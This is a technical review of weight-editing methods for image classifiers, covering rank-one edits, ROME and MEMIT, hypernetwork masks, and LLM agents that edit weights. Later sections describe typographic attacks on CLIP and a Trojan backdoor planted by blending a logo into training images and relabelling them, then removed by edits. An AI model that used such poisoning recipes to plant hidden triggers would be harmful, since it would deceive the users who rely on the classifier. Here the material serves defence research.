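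The edit's target is a set of vectors inside the network, whereas fine-tuning on the same photograph trains the network to raise its score for "police van". Fine-tuning can do this by making snow itself count as evidence for police vans, which would not help with a school bus. The edit is less likely to have this effect, although a late layer's value for a patch of road may still contain some information about the vehicle on it.

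Each edited layer consists of a convolution, a normalization step and a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The edit changes only the convolution's weights. The method searches for $\Lambda$ with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 10,000 to 80,000 steps, depending on the step size. One edit takes a little over a minute.

Santurkar and colleagues computed $C$ from the keys of the entire test set, which is 50,000 photographs for ImageNet. These photographs don't need labels, but a user who has only the model and one exemplar can't calculate $C$, which qualifies the claim that an edit requires a single example. They also measured the edited model's overall accuracy on the same photographs that $C$ protects. This probably inflates the measured accuracy only slightly, because another sample of that size would give nearly the same $C$.

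Residual networks, such as the ResNets used in these experiments, need one more adjustment. They are built from blocks, each with a skip connection that adds the block's input to the output of its layers. If someone edits a layer in the middle of a block, the skip connection still carries the unedited signal, which weakens or cancels the correction. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edit only the last convolution before the addition and treat the sum as that layer's output. The edited convolution then has to compensate for traces of snow in the skip connection's signal as well as in its own input.

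### Which parts of the method matter

Santurkar and colleagues tested variants of the edit on their restyled photographs. They measured what share of the errors caused by restyling each edit removed, net of any new errors, separately for the target class and for other classes that contained the same concept. They considered only edits that lowered overall accuracy by no more than 0.25 percentage points.

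Removing the rank-one limit made the edits much less effective on both groups. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that the limit stops the layer from overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the few exemplars it is given. This agrees with what Bau and colleagues found for domes. It also fits the number of adjustable weights, because a layer with a million or more can match a few dozen vectors in countless ways, most of which have nothing to do with snow in general.

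Santurkar and colleagues also changed where in the picture the edit applies. Bau and colleagues impose the new mapping only where the concept appears, but Santurkar and colleagues got better results by imposing it on the whole picture, as they did for the snow edit on the police van. Away from the road, the original and altered photographs are identical, so the extra terms mostly keep the layer's output there unchanged. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that this further restrains the edit. Another possible reason for the better results is that in late layers each vector draws on a large part of the picture. Snow on the road then also disturbs the vectors computed for the van, and an edit restricted to the road isn't designed to correct those.

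Using more exemplars and editing later layers both generally helped. In a VGG16 with ten exemplars per edit, the share of errors removed rose steadily with depth, both for the target class and for other classes. Training only the same layer on labels also tended to work better on the target class in later layers, but its results on other classes seemed to get worse. Both methods change the same weights, so the difference must come from what each one optimizes and how tightly it constrains the change.

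None of this explains why later layers are better for classifiers. For generators, Bau and colleagues chose a layer by testing the memory analogy's assumption that each location's vector can be understood without its neighbours. They rendered small patches in isolation and compared them with the same patches cut from full pictures. Layers 6 to 11 were the most suitable in one generator, and layers 4 and higher in another. A classifier doesn't render anything, so Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer by trial and error. For each concept and style, they tried several layers and step sizes on 30% of the restyled test photographs, including photographs from other classes, and kept the best. An edit may therefore use only three exemplars, but choosing its settings required many more pictures. For the snow edit, they had too few real photographs to tune on, so they edited the last convolution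 of VGG16 with 20,000 steps, settings that had done well on the restyled photographs.

### Is it the memory or just the low rank?

The ablations don't show how much $C^{-1}$ contributes. Santurkar and colleagues removed the rank limit and the direction computed with $C^{-1}$ together, as did Bau and colleagues in their unconstrained comparison. The good results might therefore come from the choice of direction or from having few numbers to adjust.

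Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, tried to separate these. They dropped the associative memory and replaced the weights $W$ of one layer with $W+UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices. They trained $U$ and $V$ so that the layer's output for the altered photograph approached its output for the original. At rank one, $U$ corresponds to $\Lambda$ and $V$ to $C^{-1}k_*$, except that gradient descent determines the direction from the exemplars alone. This method, called direct low-rank editing, needs no $C$ and no extra photographs. They compared it with the original method on a VGG16 and a vision transformer, across 136 combinations of concept and style, and concluded that much of the original method's effectiveness comes from the low rank alone.

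That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test generalization across classes, which is the main appeal of the 2021 method. Brown and colleagues took exemplars from every class in the test, whereas Santurkar and colleagues took theirs from one class and tested on others. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their task easier and that they don't know whether direct editing would carry over to new classes. Their comparison therefore can't show that choosing the direction is unnecessary.

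Brown and colleagues also disclose that their version of the original method departed from it by subtracting the average key before computing $C$. Without the average, $C$ no longer reflects a direction that all keys share, so an update may run along that direction and change the layer's output for every key. They suspect the effect was small because the networks normalize their features at or near the edited layers, but they had not yet measured it. If the subtraction did do harm, it put the original method at a disadvantage in the comparison.

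One result suggests that the direction does matter. When Brown and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted the restyled test photographs, direct low-rank editing lost more of its accuracy than the original method did, in both networks. The cleanest experiment would keep the rank at one, vary only the direction ($C^{-1}k_*$, plain $k_*$ or a learned one), and test on classes that supplied no exemplars, but neither paper reports it. For now, the evidence for limiting the rank is considerably stronger than the evidence for using $C^{-1}$.

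### The same update in language models

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula to change facts in language models, in a method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME uses as the key the vector that represents "Space Needle" at a middle layer, and estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text. The edited matrix has no nonlinear step after it, so the formula for $\Lambda$ applies exactly. No second photograph supplies the value, so ROME searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris", which means that, unlike the edit to a classifier, it depends on the desired answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer.

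A single rank-one change does not scale to long lists of corrections. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied 10,000 ROME edits one after another to a model with six billion parameters. The model then gave the new answer only 21% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27% to 0.9%. Their alternative, MEMIT, inserts all the pairs together:

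$$\Delta=RK_1^\top(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},$$

where $K_1$ holds the new keys, $R$ the corrections they need, and $C_0$ plays the part of $C$. The new pairs now compete with the old ones in a single least-squares problem instead of overriding them, and MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. It reached 97% on the new facts and left accuracy on unrelated ones almost unchanged. A designer with a long list of faults in an image classifier might likewise do better to correct them together, though these experiments don't separate the benefit of solving jointly from that of using several layers.

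Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by causal tracing, which is meant to locate where a model stores a fact. They scrambled the subject of a sentence, restored the model's internal vectors a few at a time, and noted which restorations brought back the right answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing does not predict where an edit will work. For 652 facts, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. At the layer ROME uses by default, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

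Hase and colleagues studied facts in text, so their result may not transfer unchanged to snow in photographs. But it counts against choosing which layer of a classifier to edit by where the network represents snow most clearly. Santurkar and colleagues tried several layers, which avoids assuming that the clearest layer is the best one to edit but requires extra test images. Later methods for image classifiers instead learn which weights to edit, or use a score that attributes the error to particular layers.

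## Can an edit adapt a classifier to a new environment?

An edit made from a single altered photograph can reduce a classifier's mistakes in surroundings that were rare in its training data, sometimes even for classes that weren't used in the edit. Such a change of surroundings is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Most of the evidence that edits help with distribution shift comes from two tests by Santurkar and colleagues, one with a small set of real photographs and the other with a large set of restyled ones.

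### Vehicles on snow

For the test on real photographs, Santurkar and colleagues edited a VGG16 trained on ImageNet to treat snowy road as road, with the police van as the only exemplar. They then collected pictures of seven other ImageNet classes whose pictures often include roads: school buses, fire trucks, racing cars, motor scooters, army tanks, traffic lights and car wheels. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each class name followed by "on snow", and kept pictures that clearly showed both the object and a snowy road. They found about 20 photographs per class, but only 9 of traffic lights.

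The edit lowered the network's error rate on these photographs, and accuracy improved on several classes. Fine-tuning on the same exemplar didn't help, whether it trained one layer (local fine-tuning) or that layer and all later ones (global fine-tuning).

The test set is too small to show how large the improvement is. One changed prediction moves the error rate by 5 percentage points in a class with 20 photographs, and by 11 in a class with 9. If the edit had no real effect, each changed prediction would be as likely to be a new error as a correction. Six changes would then all go the same way about 3% of the time, and five about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the smallest improvement that would be statistically significant on its own in a class of 20 is therefore six corrections with no new errors, a drop of 30 points. The pooled result for all 129 or so photographs is more reliable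 than the result for any one class.

The test had other limits that more photographs would not fix. It used one network, one exemplar and one kind of weather, and a different van or snow texture might have produced a better or worse edit. Choosing clear pictures by hand also left out the blizzards and half-buried cars that a self-driving system would have to deal with.

Snow wasn't entirely new to the network, because ImageNet has classes such as "ski" that often come with snow. The network already had features for snow, and the edit changed how it used them. The edit did little harm to the classification of ImageNet's own snow scenes. Adapting the network to a less familiar texture, such as volcanic ash on a road, might be harder.

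### A larger test on restyled photographs

To get more test cases, Santurkar and colleagues used the restyled images from their probe for finding prediction rules. Each case pairs a concept with a style, such as wheels with wood. They kept a concept only if it affected at least three classes, appeared in at least 20% of each class's test images, and reduced accuracy on those images by at least 15% when restyled. These thresholds are low, since an ImageNet class could qualify with ten test photographs, two of which the network got wrong after the restyling.

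The researchers used eight of their 14 styles: black and white, floral, autumn colours, furry, graffiti, gravel, snow and wooden. For each case they took three or ten exemplars from one randomly chosen target class, all with the same texture, and tested the edit on other photographs containing the concept, some from the target class and some from other classes. They ran the test once with the exemplars' texture and once with two held-out textures of the same style.

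The suite covers four networks. A VGG16 with 73.7% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 75.8% were trained on ImageNet. A second VGG16 and a ResNet-18, each with about 54% accuracy, were trained on Places-365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories.

The measure of success is the share of errors corrected,

$$\text{errors corrected}=\frac{N_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}},$$

where $N$ counts the network's errors on restyled photographs before and after the edit. It includes only photographs that the network classified correctly before the restyling, since an edit to "wheel" shouldn't have to fix errors that have nothing to do with wheels. If an edit reduces 40 errors to 30, it has corrected 25% of them. If the number rises to 46, the score is −15%.

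The score reflects only the net change in errors, so a fall from 40 errors to 30 could mean ten corrections, or fifteen corrections and five new errors. It is also unstable when there are few errors initially. A rise from 4 errors to 6, for example, gives a score of −50%. Santurkar and colleagues average the scores over cases, so a few cases with few initial errors could change the average substantially.

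Editing reduced errors in classes that supplied no exemplars, often by more than 20 percentage points, even when the edit used only three exemplars. The improvement extended to the held-back textures. Fine-tuning did well on the target class, including with new textures, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed. Using more exemplars or permitting a larger loss of overall accuracy did not solve this, and either change often made it worse.

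This is good evidence that edits generalize across classes and fine-tuning on the same few images doesn't, but weaker evidence that edits adapt a classifier to a new environment. An edit that corrects 20% of 40 errors still leaves 32. The same style-transfer model also produced both the exemplars and the test images, so good scores may partly reflect its artefacts. The snow test, although small, is useful because its exemplar contained a real snow texture and its test photographs were real.

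### How much data did the edits need?

Santurkar and colleagues claim that their approach requires virtually no additional data collection. That is true of the exemplars, but tuning the edits also required restyled photographs with correct labels. For a VGG16, they used these photographs to choose among 20 candidate edits per case, one for each pairing of four layers with five combinations of step size and number of steps.

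The snow test partly addresses this objection. Santurkar and colleagues report that tuning the settings directly on the snow photographs would have given similar results to borrowing them from the synthetic suite, so settings can transfer from one environment to another. But someone with a new kind of network would first have to build a similar suite or guess the settings.

Editing and fine-tuning got the same kind of tuning, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It is less fair as a comparison of what a designer could do, because the experiments fine-tuned only on exemplars from one class. A designer who has restyled and labelled photographs from dozens of classes can train on all of them.

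### Is a new environment harder than a bad habit?

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue that rank-one editing is poorly suited to adapting a classifier to new environments and works better for removing the influence of something already in the training data. They give two reasons, both based on the keys and values described earlier.

The first concerns the matrix $C=KK^\top$, which summarizes the stored keys. The key for a new concept may have a component $r$ that no combination of stored keys can produce. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue that $C$ doesn't capture this component, so the update can't fully separate the new key from the old ones and will disrupt what the layer already does.

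I​n practice this seems a minor worry. The formula uses $C^{-1}$, and $C$ has an inverse only if the stored keys span the whole space, in which case $r$ is zero. Santurkar and colleagues computed $C$ from every location in tens of thousands of photographs, while a key has only hundreds of entries, so their keys probably did span the space or come close. And a nonzero $r$ would actually make it easier to protect the stored keys. Since $r$ is at right angles to all of them, one can update the weights along it:

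$$W'=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,r^\top}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

For a stored key, $r^\top k_i=0$, so the output doesn't change. For the new key, $r^\top k_*=\lVert r\rVert^2$, so the output is exactly $v_*$. The risk is to inputs that are neither stored nor part of the edit. If the keys for fog and sand have a component along $r$, the edit changes how the layer processes them too, and nothing in $C$ prevents this.

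Their other reason is about sample size, and it is more convincing. Snow comes as powder, slush and ruts, and one picture gives only a rough estimate of the key they share. If the squared error of the estimate is at most $\delta/m$ with $m$ samples, where $\delta$ measures how much the new environment varies, then guaranteeing an error below $\varepsilon^2$ takes

$$m\ge\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon^2}$$

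samples. Halving the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many pictures. This fits the finding that edits improve with more exemplars. However, the 2021 edits also worked on textures that were missing from the exemplars, so for wood, gravel and the like the variation can't have been too great for a handful of pictures.

### Editing from one misclassified photograph

Yang, Huang and colleagues edit the network without requiring the designer to know that snow is the problem. They fine-tune it on one misclassified photograph, changing only a small share of its weights, and they train a second network to select those weights.

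They work with vision transformers, which are stacks of blocks, each with an attention layer that passes information between parts of the image and a feed-forward layer that processes each part separately. To narrow down which layers to edit, they fine-tuned three consecutive layers at a time on 100 photographs of volleyballs that the network had misclassified as basketballs. Feed-forward layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance of generalization and locality, while changing attention layers altered too many unrelated predictions. Volleyballs are also one of the 16 groups of natural photographs in their benchmark, so the choice of layers wasn't fully independent of the test.

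The second network, called a hypernetwork because its output configures another network, receives the photograph's representation and returns a mask $m$ of ones and zeros. The edited weights are

$$\phi^*=\phi+m\odot\Delta\phi,$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the change that fine-tuning makes and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so a weight with a zero in the mask stays as it was.

Training the hypernetwork would normally take a large collection of mistakes. Yang, Huang and colleagues make artificial ones with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture onto another. The patch usually changes the network's prediction. In each round of training, the hypernetwork outputs a mask, and five steps of fine-tuning on the selected weights push the prediction for the pasted picture back toward the prediction for the original. Training then adjusts the hypernetwork so that its masks do this better and select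 fewer weights. The training takes about nine hours on one graphics card and must be done once for each network to be edited.

A CutMix pair resembles an exemplar because it has an original picture and an altered one. But the patches come from unrelated pictures and are placed at random, so they carry no information about snow or any other concept. Yang, Huang and colleagues say they have only empirical evidence that masks learned this way suit real mistakes, and no explanation of why.

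### What their benchmark measures

The benchmark has three parts, chosen to make a standard vision transformer fail. The largest contains 2,354 photographs from Flickr. Yang, Huang and colleagues found them by searching for pictures where the transformer's predictions differed most from those of a stronger one, and two members of the team checked the labels. They sorted the photographs into 16 groups by correct label and wrong prediction, such as ambulances classified as minibuses or bananas classified as a grocery store. The other two parts are computer-generated. One has 860 oil paintings of objects from 22 classes, and the other has 1,092 pictures of objects from 32 classes under stage lighting.

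They edit the network on one picture at a time and compute three figures. The success rate is the share of edits that correct the picture they were made from. The generalization rate is the share of other pictures in the same group that the edit also gets right. For a group $\mathcal S$,

$$\text{GR}(\mathcal S)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|\,(|\mathcal S|-1)}\sum_{a\in\mathcal S}\ \sum_{\substack{b\in\mathcal S\\ b\neq a}}\mathbb 1\big[\text{the network edited on } a \text{ is right about } b\big].$$

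The 123 volleyball photographs give 123 edits, each tested on the other 122 photographs, for a total of 15,006 checks. The locality rate is the share of unrelated pictures whose prediction the edit does not change, measured on pictures that were already difficult for the network to classify.

The generalization rate measures different things in different parts of the benchmark. Every picture in a natural group has the same correct label and the same wrong one, so an edit can score well by making the network more likely to answer "volleyball" and less likely to answer "basketball", without fixing whatever caused the confusion. The oil paintings are a better test of adapting to an environment, because an edit made on a painted stingray has to help with a painted syringe, much as the edit made on a police van had to help with a school bus.

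Most of the methods they compared had a success rate close to 100%, but they fell short on generalization or locality in different ways:

- LoRA, which trains a low-rank change to the attention layers, preserved unrelated predictions but generalized poorly.
- KE and MEND, which train a network to produce the weight changes themselves, disturbed unrelated predictions after edits on natural photographs and generalized poorly on the generated ones.
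- T-Patcher, which adds a single neuron, generalized well from some pictures and badly from others.
- ROME, the rank-one method for language models, showed little promise on vision transformers.

ROME and the 2021 method use the same formula, but ROME derives its target value from the desired label, whereas the 2021 method takes it from a photograph of the familiar concept. The 2021 method therefore may not fail where ROME did. Yang, Huang and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, so their results don't show which approach adapts a network better when the designer knows the concept.

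The hypernetwork method struck the best balance, and it could be tuned to change between 0.83% and 12.4% of the network's weights. To test whether the hypernetwork's choice of weights mattered, the experiment replaced its masks, which select the weights to change, with random masks of the same size. The random masks were clearly worse only when fewer than 1.65% of the weights could change. Above that level, much of the benefit seems to come from changing few weights, regardless of which ones. The hypernetwork's masks did overlap more for pictures from the same group than for pictures from different groups, which suggests that they partly reflect the kind of mistake. Averaging the masks from two or three pictures of the same group also improved the results.

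### Later work on vision transformers

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, take a different view of where to edit, finding that attention layers influence a vision transformer's predictions more than feed-forward layers do. Their method identifies the parts of the attention layers most responsible for a mistake, removes the features those parts contribute, and learns a projection that limits the effect on other images. They report better generalization and locality than earlier methods. Long-Kai Huang, a co-author, also worked on the 2024 method.

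The two findings are compatible. A layer that strongly influences predictions may be a bad place for fine-tuning because any change there affects many images, but it may still be a good place to remove one specific contribution. Hase and colleagues' work on language models is another reason not to assume that the most influential layer is the best one to edit.

The 2024 method did much worse in a comparison by other researchers. In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers on medical images and corrected mistakes from a validation set. Their own method restricts the weight change to directions that the model barely uses on 500 correctly classified training images, which is the same idea as updating along $r$. In the table, "sparse mask" is Yang, Huang and colleagues' method and "null space" is Liu, Zhou and colleagues' method.

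| Task | Test images | Mistakes fixed, sparse mask | Change in accuracy (points) | Mistakes fixed, null space | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 12 of 14 | −3.27 | 14 of 14 | −0.36 |
| Skin lesions | 2,005 | 77 of 93 | −28.38 | 92 of 93 | −1.00 |
| Organs | 17,778 | 3 of 3 | +0.06 | 3 of 3 | +0.23 |
| Retina | 400 | 27 of 38 | −9.25 | 38 of 38 | −0.50 |
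| Liver fibrosis, task 1 | 141 | 6 of 11 | −33.33 | 11 of 11 | −5.68 |
| Liver fibrosis, task 2 | 141 | 1 of 8 | 0.00 | 8 of 8 | −4.25 |

On skin lesions, even ordinary fine-tuning lost only 4 points and fixed all 93 mistakes. Yang, Huang and colleagues designed and tested their method for one correction at a time, while these tasks involve up to 93, which may partly explain the difference. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. Still, a loss of 28 points is hard to explain by tuning alone, and is a reason to doubt that the 2024 results carry over to other data.

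In this comparison, neither method seems good at correcting mistakes beyond the ones it was given. The "mistakes fixed" columns count only the images used to make the edit. If the corrections to 92 skin lesions had generalized, accuracy on new lesions should have risen, but it fell by a point. The mistakes also came from the same datasets as the training images, so the comparison doesn't test whether an edit can adapt a classifier to a new hospital or scanner.

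### Language models as editors

In the newest experiments, a language model chooses the changes. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) gave agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 access to an image classifier's weights. The agents could run the classifier a limited number of times, read some of its weights and make up to eight changes, but they couldn't see images or use gradients.

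In one task that resembles a new environment, the classifier misclassifies sketches of some class. The agent gets eight of these sketches with their correct label, along with 64 reference images whose predictions should stay the same. Ropinski and Kranz score the edit as the share of targeted errors it corrects minus the share of other images it spoils. On ordinary networks, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.77 with a ResNet-18 and 0.82 with a vision transformer, while the other agent scored 0.72 and 0.81.

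These are high scores, but the edits are narrow. The agents nearly always changed the network's final layer, and Claude's changes mostly had the form

$$W'=W+\beta\,(e_t-e_y)\,d^\top,$$

where $d$ is a direction that distinguishes the eight sketches from the reference images, and $e_t$ and $e_y$ select the rows for the correct class and the wrongly predicted one. Such an edit changes the scores of only two classes. If it teaches the network that certain sketches show dogs and not horses, it can't correct a sketch of a guitar that the network takes for a house. The snow edit changes a feature that every class can use, so it can help with classes the designer never thought of.

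The agents' edits also lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 4 points across all the tasks in the study, more than ten times the loss that Santurkar and colleagues allowed.

### Changes that an edit can undo completely

Some changes of environment are much easier to correct than snow because they follow a fixed formula. Suppose a classifier moves to a new system that feeds it photographic negatives, so that each brightness value $x$ arrives as $x'=1-x$. If the first layer used to compute $w^\top x+b$, then

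$$w^\top x+b=-w^\top x'+\Big(b+\sum_i w_i\Big).$$

Reversing the sign of the weights and adding their sum to the constant restores the old output exactly, apart from small errors at the image edges in convolutional networks. The edit needs no exemplars and works for every class at once.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, tested whether an agent can find such corrections without knowing what went wrong. They planted faults in networks for classification and two other vision tasks. The faults included inverted or rotated images, reversed colour channels and weights stored in the wrong order. A Claude Opus 5.5 agent recovered at least 80% of the lost performance in 123 of 162 faulty networks and left all 21 fault-free networks unchanged.

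The agent's advantage came from working out what was wrong. On the segmentation and detection networks, a script written afterwards with knowledge of the fault types repaired 30 of 48, almost as many as the agent's 33. On five fault types that the script didn't cover, the agent repaired all 15 networks, while the script repaired 4.

No formula can turn a photograph of a snowy road into one of a dry road, because snow hides what lies beneath it and looks different in every picture. Li and colleagues found that even the faults they planted were only partly repaired when the change was hard to invert, for example when they had shuffled the 256 input channels of a layer and the agent had to work out the original order. A designer whose classifier fails in a new place should therefore check the colour format and image processing before making any exemplars, because a fault there may have an exact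 fix.

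## Can a weight edit make a classifier ignore a spurious feature?

A designer can remove a feature's influence by mapping it to what the network computes when the feature is missing. The snow edit replaced one road surface with another, so later layers still received evidence of a road. To make a classifier ignore a sticker, the designer would take the keys from a photograph with the sticker and the values from the same photograph without it, so that later layers receive the features of the object alone.

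The update formula stays the same when the goal is to make a classifier ignore a spurious feature. The edit still needs a second image, in which something such as bare skin or blank paper replaces the feature, and it only helps if the classifier treats that replacement as irrelevant.

### The word "iPod"

Santurkar and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions. CLIP computes a vector for each image and each piece of text, and its training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. To use it as a classifier without further training, one writes out the class names and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. Gabriel Goh and colleagues had found that writing in an image easily fools this classifier. If someone attaches a paper label reading "iPod" to a household object, CLIP labels the object an iPod.

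To reproduce the effect on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, Santurkar and colleagues photographed a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet tissue, a vase and a wine bottle. They photographed each object on its own, with a blank piece of paper attached, and with "iPod" handwritten on the paper. CLIP recognized the objects with blank paper but not the ones with the word. The blank-paper control shows that the word causes the mistake and that an edit can safely map the word to blank paper.

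They made two exemplars and used each one alone. The first was the photograph of the teapot with the handwritten word, and the second was an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the typed word "iPod" pasted on. They covered the text in each with a white patch to make a version without the feature. They edited the last convolutional layer, using settings that had worked well on the restyled photographs.

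Editing with either exemplar alone corrected all the errors. The can opener result is more convincing because the teapot was also one of the six test objects. The can opener edit had to carry over to six new objects and from typed text to handwriting.

Fine-tuning did worse. Training one layer corrected only some of the errors. Training that layer and all later ones corrected most of them, but only with certain settings. It also made the network associate the word "iPod" with teapots, the class of the training photograph, and made it less accurate on ordinary pictures of iPods. Fine-tuning on the police van carries the same risk, since the network could learn to treat snow as evidence of a police van.

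The edit didn't substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, including those of iPods. It could have made iPods harder to recognize, because the word might be legitimate evidence when it appears on a real one, but CLIP can presumably recognize the device from its shape.

Six successes out of six is a small sample. A method that worked 61% of the time would succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time. The photographs also had plain backgrounds, which probably made the objects easy to recognize once the word no longer interfered.

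### Would the edit work for another word?

Santurkar and colleagues tested only the word "iPod", so their experiment doesn't show whether the edited network ignores writing in general or only that word. A different word, such as "pizza", might still fool it.

There is some reason to expect the edit to be narrow. Suppose the layer's output for a written word is $t+u_{\text{word}}$, where $t$ is common to all writing and $u_{\text{word}}$ is specific to the word, and let $b$ be the output for blank paper. Ignoring the layer's nonlinear steps, the edit adds $b-t-u_{\text{iPod}}$, scaled by how strongly the key responds to the edit. Even if "pizza" gets the full correction, the output becomes

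$$t+u_{\text{pizza}}+(b-t-u_{\text{iPod}})=b+u_{\text{pizza}}-u_{\text{iPod}}.$$

The edit doesn't remove the part specific to "pizza", which is what makes CLIP predict "pizza". The edit could protect against other words only if $u$ were small at the edited layer. But this was the last convolutional layer, where the network's features probably already encode which word is in the image.

Larger test sets now exist that could settle the question. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses one with 1,000 images in 100 categories and another with 171 photographs of everyday objects carrying sticky notes. The problem is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies typographic attacks on household robots, reports that written words reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models tested on the SCAM benchmark.

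Kim and Do repeated the experiment on three CLIP vision transformers. They estimated how text in a picture shifts the network's final representation by comparing pictures with and without the text, and subtracted the shift that an untrained network would also show. They then trained a few weights near the end of the network to move the representation 1.5 times as far in the opposite direction. They trained on four reference pictures and tested on the rest of a set with six classes and 15 augmented pictures per class.

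| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures without text | 75.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pictures with text, unedited network | 48.9 | 76.7 | 38.9 |
| Retraining on labels | 80.0 | 66.7 | 98.8 |
| Direct matching | 97.7 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Kim and Do's weight edit | 98.9 | 99.0 | 93.3 |

Direct matching, a baseline Kim and Do adapted from the 2021 method, trains the network to give a picture with text the same representation as the picture without it. On ViT-B/16, it did almost as well as their own edit, with a difference of about one picture. Retraining did best on the largest network. The examples Kim and Do show also have "iPod" written on them, so this experiment doesn't show that an edit carries over to other words either.

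Defences against writing in general usually rely on more data or a different kind of change. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes PAINT, which fine-tunes CLIP on synthetic pictures with misleading text and then takes a weighted average of the old and new weights. *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses the components that read text.

### Logos planted in the training data

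Yang, Akhtar and colleagues planted spurious features themselves to test edits against them more systematically. Their first experiment used Trojans, which are hidden rules that an attacker inserts by tampering with the training data. They blended a Firefox logo into 0.1% of ImageNet's training pictures and 1% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and relabelled the altered pictures as the first class on the list. A ResNet-18 trained on these data assigned most pictures with the logo to that class, whatever else they showed.

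The edits were compared with fine-tuning the last convolutional layer and with A-ClArC, an earlier method that adds a module to the network to counter the unwanted feature. In the table, "Attacks" is the share of pictures with the logo that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

| Method | Clean samples used | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 attacks (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet attacks (%) |
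| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 93.7 | 99.9 | 69.1 | 87.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.8 | 73.1 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.6 | 13.2 | 68.4 | 21.9 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.5 | 6.3 | 67.2 | 8.7 |
| Edit, last layer | 1 | 92.9 | 2.6 | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| Edit, chosen layers | 1 | 93.7 | 1.3 | 66.8 | 1.6 |
| Edit, chosen layers | 20 | 93.6 | 0.3 | 68.8 | 0.1 |

A single pair of pictures was enough to disable the Trojan almost completely, while fine-tuning on one picture barely helped. In a network trained with logos in several positions, an edit based on one picture with the logo at the bottom right reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 6.4% there, and to less than 10% in three other positions. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues got similar results with a Phoenix logo, but they made a new edit for it. They don't report whether an edit against one logo has any effect on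 the other, and the iPod experiment has the same gap.

Like the 2021 method, the edit needs more than one clean sample. Besides the key statistics $C$, it uses ordinary labelled pictures to check overall accuracy after each round of editing. It stops if accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit, which is 3 percentage points for Trojans and 7 for spurious correlations. Santurkar and colleagues allowed 0.25. The losses in the table are smaller than the 3- and 7-point limits, but an edit from one ImageNet picture still lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

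Why does this work so well? Yang, Akhtar and colleagues credit the fact that the network saw the logo in training, so that $C$ already includes its key. But adding the key to $C$ makes no difference to the edit when $C$ has an inverse, because

$$(C+k_*k_*^\top)^{-1}k_*=\frac{C^{-1}k_*}{1+k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The update direction differs only in length, and $\Lambda$ can make up for the difference. A simpler explanation is that the logo looks nearly the same in every picture, whereas snow doesn't. The network also already classifies the picture correctly when the logo is missing, so the edit has a good target.

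### Logos and patches that predict the right label

A spurious correlation is harder to notice than a Trojan because it often helps the classifier predict correctly. In a second experiment, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues added the logo to 60% of the training images in ImageNet's first class and 50% of those in CIFAR-10's first class, without changing any labels. The trained networks were then more accurate on that class when the logo was present. A network that ignores the logo should be equally accurate with and without it.

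Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also tested a spurious feature that was already in the data. In ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, some benign lesions have coloured patches beside them, which mislead classifiers in the same way as band-aids. The researchers made clean samples by hand, covering the patches with skin copied from elsewhere in the picture, and edited an EfficientNet-B4, another convolutional network. The edits used ten clean samples for ISIC and one for the other datasets, unless the table lists a different number.

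| Accuracy (%), without → with the spurious feature | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ISIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 94.4 → 100 | 81.3 → 91.7 | 61.5 → 87.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 samples | 89.0 → 99.6 | 64.6 → 75.0 | 53.0 → 64.5 |
| A-ClArC, 20 samples | 76.8 → 79.3 | 75.7 → 82.3 | 54.5 → 59.5 |
| Edit, last layer | 96.7 → 98.9 | 81.3 → 87.5 | 60.0 → 64.5 |
| Edit, chosen layers | 94.3 → 96.2 | 81.7 → 85.8 | 61.0 → 62.5 |
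| Edit, chosen layers, 20 samples | 94.3 → 94.4 | 81.3 → 83.3 | – |

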